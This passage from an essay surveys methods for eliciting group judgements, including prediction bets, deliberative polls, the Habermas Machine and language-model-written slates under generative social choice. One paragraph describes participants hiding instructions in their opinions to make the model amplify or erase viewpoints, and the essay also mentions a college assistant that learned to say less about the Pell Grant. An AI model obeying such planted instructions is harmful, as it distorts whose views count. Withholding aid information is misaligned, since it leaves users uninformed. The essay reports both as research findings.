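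However, if nobody else tests the product, everyone will state 0.5. You can predict that without testing the product, so you have no reason to test it either. Camara and colleagues prove that in the best equilibrium, the estimate approaches the population's true average as the group grows. Even in the worst equilibrium, the estimate ends up no worse than that of somebody who knew the odds in advance but asked no one. In some cases, giving people a little information at the start removes the bad equilibrium.

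The method works because people keep learning until their remaining errors are nearly uncorrelated, which makes averaging safe. But it recovers only the average. Suppose half the population would gain some amount from a product and the other half would lose the same amount. You then can't infer anything about the average from your own value, so the bet gives you no reason to learn your value, and everybody states 0. The average is right, but the organiser can't tell a divided population from an indifferent one. Camara and colleagues prove that no mechanism can reliably estimate how many people would pay a given price, even to the low standard of their worst-case guarantee.

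They also apply the idea to votes. Members of a randomly chosen committee predict the vote share, then vote. The majority usually decides, but there is a small chance that one randomly chosen member's vote decides instead. Betting on the vote share gives people a reason to learn even though a single vote rarely matters. It also encourages honest voting, because anyone who thinks the vote share is a clue to their own interests does better to learn those interests directly.

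This simple version assumes that all voters have the same amount at stake and that each learns either everything or nothing about their own value. The general version builds on a mechanism that involves buying votes, which Camara and colleagues call a nonstarter in many applications.

Other assumptions limit its use. Each person must be able to learn their own value at some finite cost, so a bet would not help voters if nobody could discover a drug's safety record. People must also share initial beliefs about what is likely. Because the organiser doesn't know how costly learning is, the payments in the proof must grow without limit as the group grows. Camara and colleagues leave experiments, small groups and tight budgets to future work, so there is no evidence yet that real people would settle on the good equilibrium.

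### Discussion before the vote

Deliberative polls give people information directly instead of paying them to look for it. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes the method, which James Fishkin introduced. Organisers poll a representative sample, let them learn about the issue and discuss it in small groups, and then poll them again. The aim is to estimate what the whole public would think if it had the same opportunity, which comes close to asking for true judgements.

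Participants may change their answers between the two polls because they learn facts, hear new arguments or give in to their group. A comparison group that only reads the material would help separate these causes. If support rose from 40% to 55% among people who read and talked, and from 40% to 52% among people who only read, reading would account for 12 of the 15 points. Without such a group, the change shows that the process affects answers, but not that it leaves people better informed.

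The briefing material is also a shared description. If it is wrong or one-sided, participants have the same problem as jurors given misleading evidence, and adding more participants doesn't help. Deliberation in separate groups can correct an error only if somebody in a group knows better.

Revel and Pénigaud point out another limit, that participants discuss and choose from a fixed set of options. Even if a group learns a great deal and finds a compromise, it may be unable to vote for it.

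### Options that nobody had proposed

The 2016 Brexit referendum offered a choice between staying in the European Union and leaving it. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses this as an example of how a fixed list can exclude intermediate options that might have had more support. It proposes having people describe their views in their own words, then having a language model write statements for them to endorse.

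The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. One model writes candidate statements from participants' opinions, and another predicts how much each participant would endorse them. The system combines the resulting rankings with Schulze's rule, which is a sensible choice because a model that writes many candidates is likely to produce near-duplicates, and the rule is independent of clones. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

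*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the study of the Habermas Machine involved 5,734 UK residents. More than 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided after using it. But finding common ground doesn't supply missing facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system assumes participants are already informed.

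A single statement also can't represent a group that remains divided. Fish and colleagues therefore produce a *slate*, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. They want the slate to satisfy *balanced justified representation*. For 100 people and five statements, this requires a way to assign 20 people to each statement so that no group of 20 or more has a shared complaint. A group has a shared complaint if all its members would rate some other statement at or above a certain level, but their assigned statements below it.

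The process has three steps:

1. A language model writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible.
2. The model predicts everybody's rating of the statement, and the process assigns the statement to the 20 people who rate it highest.
3. The process sets those 20 people aside and repeats the first two steps until there are five statements.

If the model answers perfectly, no group can have a shared complaint. Suppose a group of 20 would all rate some statement at least 5. When the first of them was assigned a statement, all 20 were still available, so the model could have chosen a statement whose 20th-highest rating was at least 5. The statement it chose had a 20th-highest rating at least as high, so everyone assigned to it, including that first member, rates it 5 or higher.

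The proof also shows how weak the guarantee is. Once one member of the group has a good statement, the remaining 19 are too few for the guarantee to cover, even if they dislike the statements assigned to them. Fish and colleagues show that a stronger version, which would rule out any change that all members of a large enough group prefer, can be impossible to satisfy.

The model must also be able to consider many people at once. If it can consider only 160 of 1,000 people at a time, no number of requests can guarantee a balanced slate of five statements. That result relies on contrived cases in which every small set of people has a statement that appeals to them and almost nobody else. If opinions follow a limited number of patterns, a random sample is enough, and its size doesn't need to grow with the population.

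### How well the slates represent people

Fish and colleagues tested the process on opinions about abortion. They surveyed 100 US residents, used GPT-4o to produce five statements, and asked 100 other residents to rate them on a scale from 0 to 6. They then assigned 20 of these raters to each statement to maximize the average rating. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write five statements from a single prompt containing all the original answers.

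| | Full process | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People who felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 | 78 |
| People who felt less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

The last row compares each slate with the statements on the other one. A violation would require a group of 20, so neither slate failed this limited test. Most of the success seems to come from the language model and the slate format, since the full process did only slightly better than a single prompt. Abortion may also be an easy topic, because the main positions are familiar and a model has probably been trained on many versions of them.

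The guarantee assumes perfect predictions. The model's predictions were good, but they differed from people's actual ratings by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

In a sequel with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) work out how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. Suppose its predictions are off by at most β points, and the statements it writes fall short of the best possible ones by up to δ points and attract at least a share γ of the supporters that the best ones would. A group must then be 1/γ times as large as before to have a guaranteed claim, and one of its members may get a statement up to 2β + δ points below the level the group could have had.

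With β and δ both at 1 and γ at 0.8, a group must be 25% larger, and the loss can be 3 points. On a six-point scale, if every member of a group would give some statement a 6, the group is guaranteed only that one member gets a statement they would rate at least 3. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process can do much better in the worst case, although their own process did far better in simulations with random errors.

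They also replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit. Suppose nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite view. A slate that gives each view the same number of words includes everybody but misrepresents the balance of opinion. Under their version of the guarantee, the majority view gets nine tenths of the words. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a balanced slate may contain redundant opinions when there is room for only a few.

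Boehmer and colleagues tested the new process on three sets of drug reviews and a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. It had the highest average score on all four, but GPT-4o wrote the statements and also did the scoring on people's behalf. On reviews of an obesity drug, the process scored 3.39 out of 6, while a slate that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the reviews scored 3.15. That difference could be due to chance. A slate can therefore look representative even if it contains nothing participants said.

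### Checking the model that writes the options

Generative methods let participants answer in their own words instead of choosing from somebody else's list, but they introduce another encoding problem because a model interprets those answers, predicts what participants would endorse and words the options.

The largest audit here, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), compared summaries by 18 language models. For two of its questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions per question and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. The summaries were less representative of people who said yes than of the others. The gap was up to 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for one about how AI changes people's lives. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

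The scores came from a judge model that the researchers had trained on human ratings. Its correlation with people's judgements was about 0.48, moderate but much better than the best general-purpose model's 0.20. People who think they are in a minority may also be wrong. When the researchers identified unusual opinions automatically instead, they found similar gaps, but fewer than one in ten of the people identified by either method were identified by both. The gap may not all be unfair, because a short summary that reflects opinions in proportion will say less about rare ones. A slate makes that choice explicit by reserving space for any group above a certain size.

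Other biases are harder to defend. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that models summarising European Parliament debates under-represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate. The summaries were also less faithful to speakers of languages with less training data, even when the models worked from official translations.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the Habermas Machine's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while its revised statements gave minority views more than proportional weight. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports that participants' own positions tended to move towards the majority. Both can be true, because a statement may mention a minority's objections while the discussion persuades some of the minority to drop them.

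Free text also lets participants manipulate the result in a new way, by hiding instructions to the model in their opinions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) finds that these instructions can amplify a viewpoint or erase others. Combining attack detection, structured summaries of opinions and further training greatly reduced these failures, but better detectors may encourage more sophisticated attacks.

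One way to avoid machine-written options is to select from what participants wrote. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) did this with online comments about campus protests and found that requiring representation made the selection more representative without making it worse on other measures of quality. But the selection can't include a compromise that nobody wrote.

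For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on one another's statements as well as the model's slate. The group adopts the slate only if no participant's statement reveals a shared complaint. If the model ignored a view held by 20 people in 100, this process would reveal the omission as long as one of them had put the view into words.

It would also give participants more to do. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI makes mediation cheaper but doesn't reduce participants' work, because they must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

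### Asking for values and reasons

A vote on statements still records what people endorse but not why. The people in the kidney interviews who valued waiting time for different reasons might all choose the same patient, then disagree once the hospital supplied a direct measure of urgency.

The *moral graph* of Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues is meant to record the values behind such choices. A chatbot asks people what they would pay attention to in a difficult situation, and writes a short description of the value behind each answer. Participants then judge whether one value is wiser than another in that situation, and each judgement becomes an arrow in a graph. The group's answer is the value the arrows lead to. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Klingefjord co-wrote, develops a related idea, called "thick models of value", for both AI systems and institutions.

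Asking for reasons could separate the different views on waiting time before anyone fits a weight to them. But the chatbot's description of a value is another encoding, and a vague one can hide a disagreement. People who think a car should ignore age and people who think it should save a child first may both accept "treat everyone as equals". Similarly, Fish and colleagues decided against statements about single aspects of a view because they expected these to produce a vague and inoffensive slate.

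### Are preferences the right thing to ask for?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that the problem is not limited to how people state their preferences. Someone might judge a blunt answer more honest than a gentle one but still prefer the gentle one overall. Training methods often treat the judgement about honesty as if it were an overall preference. They also add up preferences across people whose values conflict. The paper proposes that people instead agree on norms for each kind of AI system, and that developers align many systems with these norms rather than one system with the preferences of humanity.

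This might change what happens with the college assistant that learned to say less about the Pell Grant. The users whose preferences led to that might each accept as reasonable the norm that an adviser should tell people about aid they qualify for, even though most of these users would gain nothing from it.

Conitzer and colleagues note that when a developer trains a system on written principles, somebody still has to decide who contributes to the list and how to combine conflicting contributions. Social choice theory covers judgements, approvals and grades as well as preferences, so it is still needed when norms replace preferences. Requiring everyone to agree would avoid aggregation, but a few people could then block a norm that would help most of the others.

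*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives good reasons to ask people about norms, and Conitzer and colleagues give good reasons to expect disagreement about the answers, so the two positions are closer than they appear. Questions about norms also depend on a description, as questions about preferences do, because people can agree to a norm only in a particular wording.

Consensus is a disputed goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's theory, which treats consensus as a precondition of good discussion rather than its purpose.

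### Advice or binding decision?

Revel and Pénigaud accept that AI tools can help a group discover common ground and help its members reflect on their views in light of other people's. But they warn against using the results to make binding decisions or to justify political outcomes after the fact. They argue that a group has no collective will independent of the procedure for finding it. A summary can be reasonable without being the only reasonable one, so they compare it to a compass that shows possible directions, not a fixed marker that prescribes a route. They fear that people will come to mistake the summary for the group's decision.

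Their premise also applies to ordinary votes. Pennsylvania's result was binding, even though it probably depended on the wording of the ballot. But voters could read that wording, newspapers could criticise it and a court could review it. In the abortion study, the people whose opinions went into the slate never saw the finished statements, and the process relied on a model's predictions of how they would have rated them. If a council adopted such a slate directly, it would be adopting statements that nobody had voted for.

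Having people vote on the finished statements would address much of this objection, because their own answers would then decide the outcome. But the model would have written the ballot text, so that text would need the same tests as any other ballot wording.
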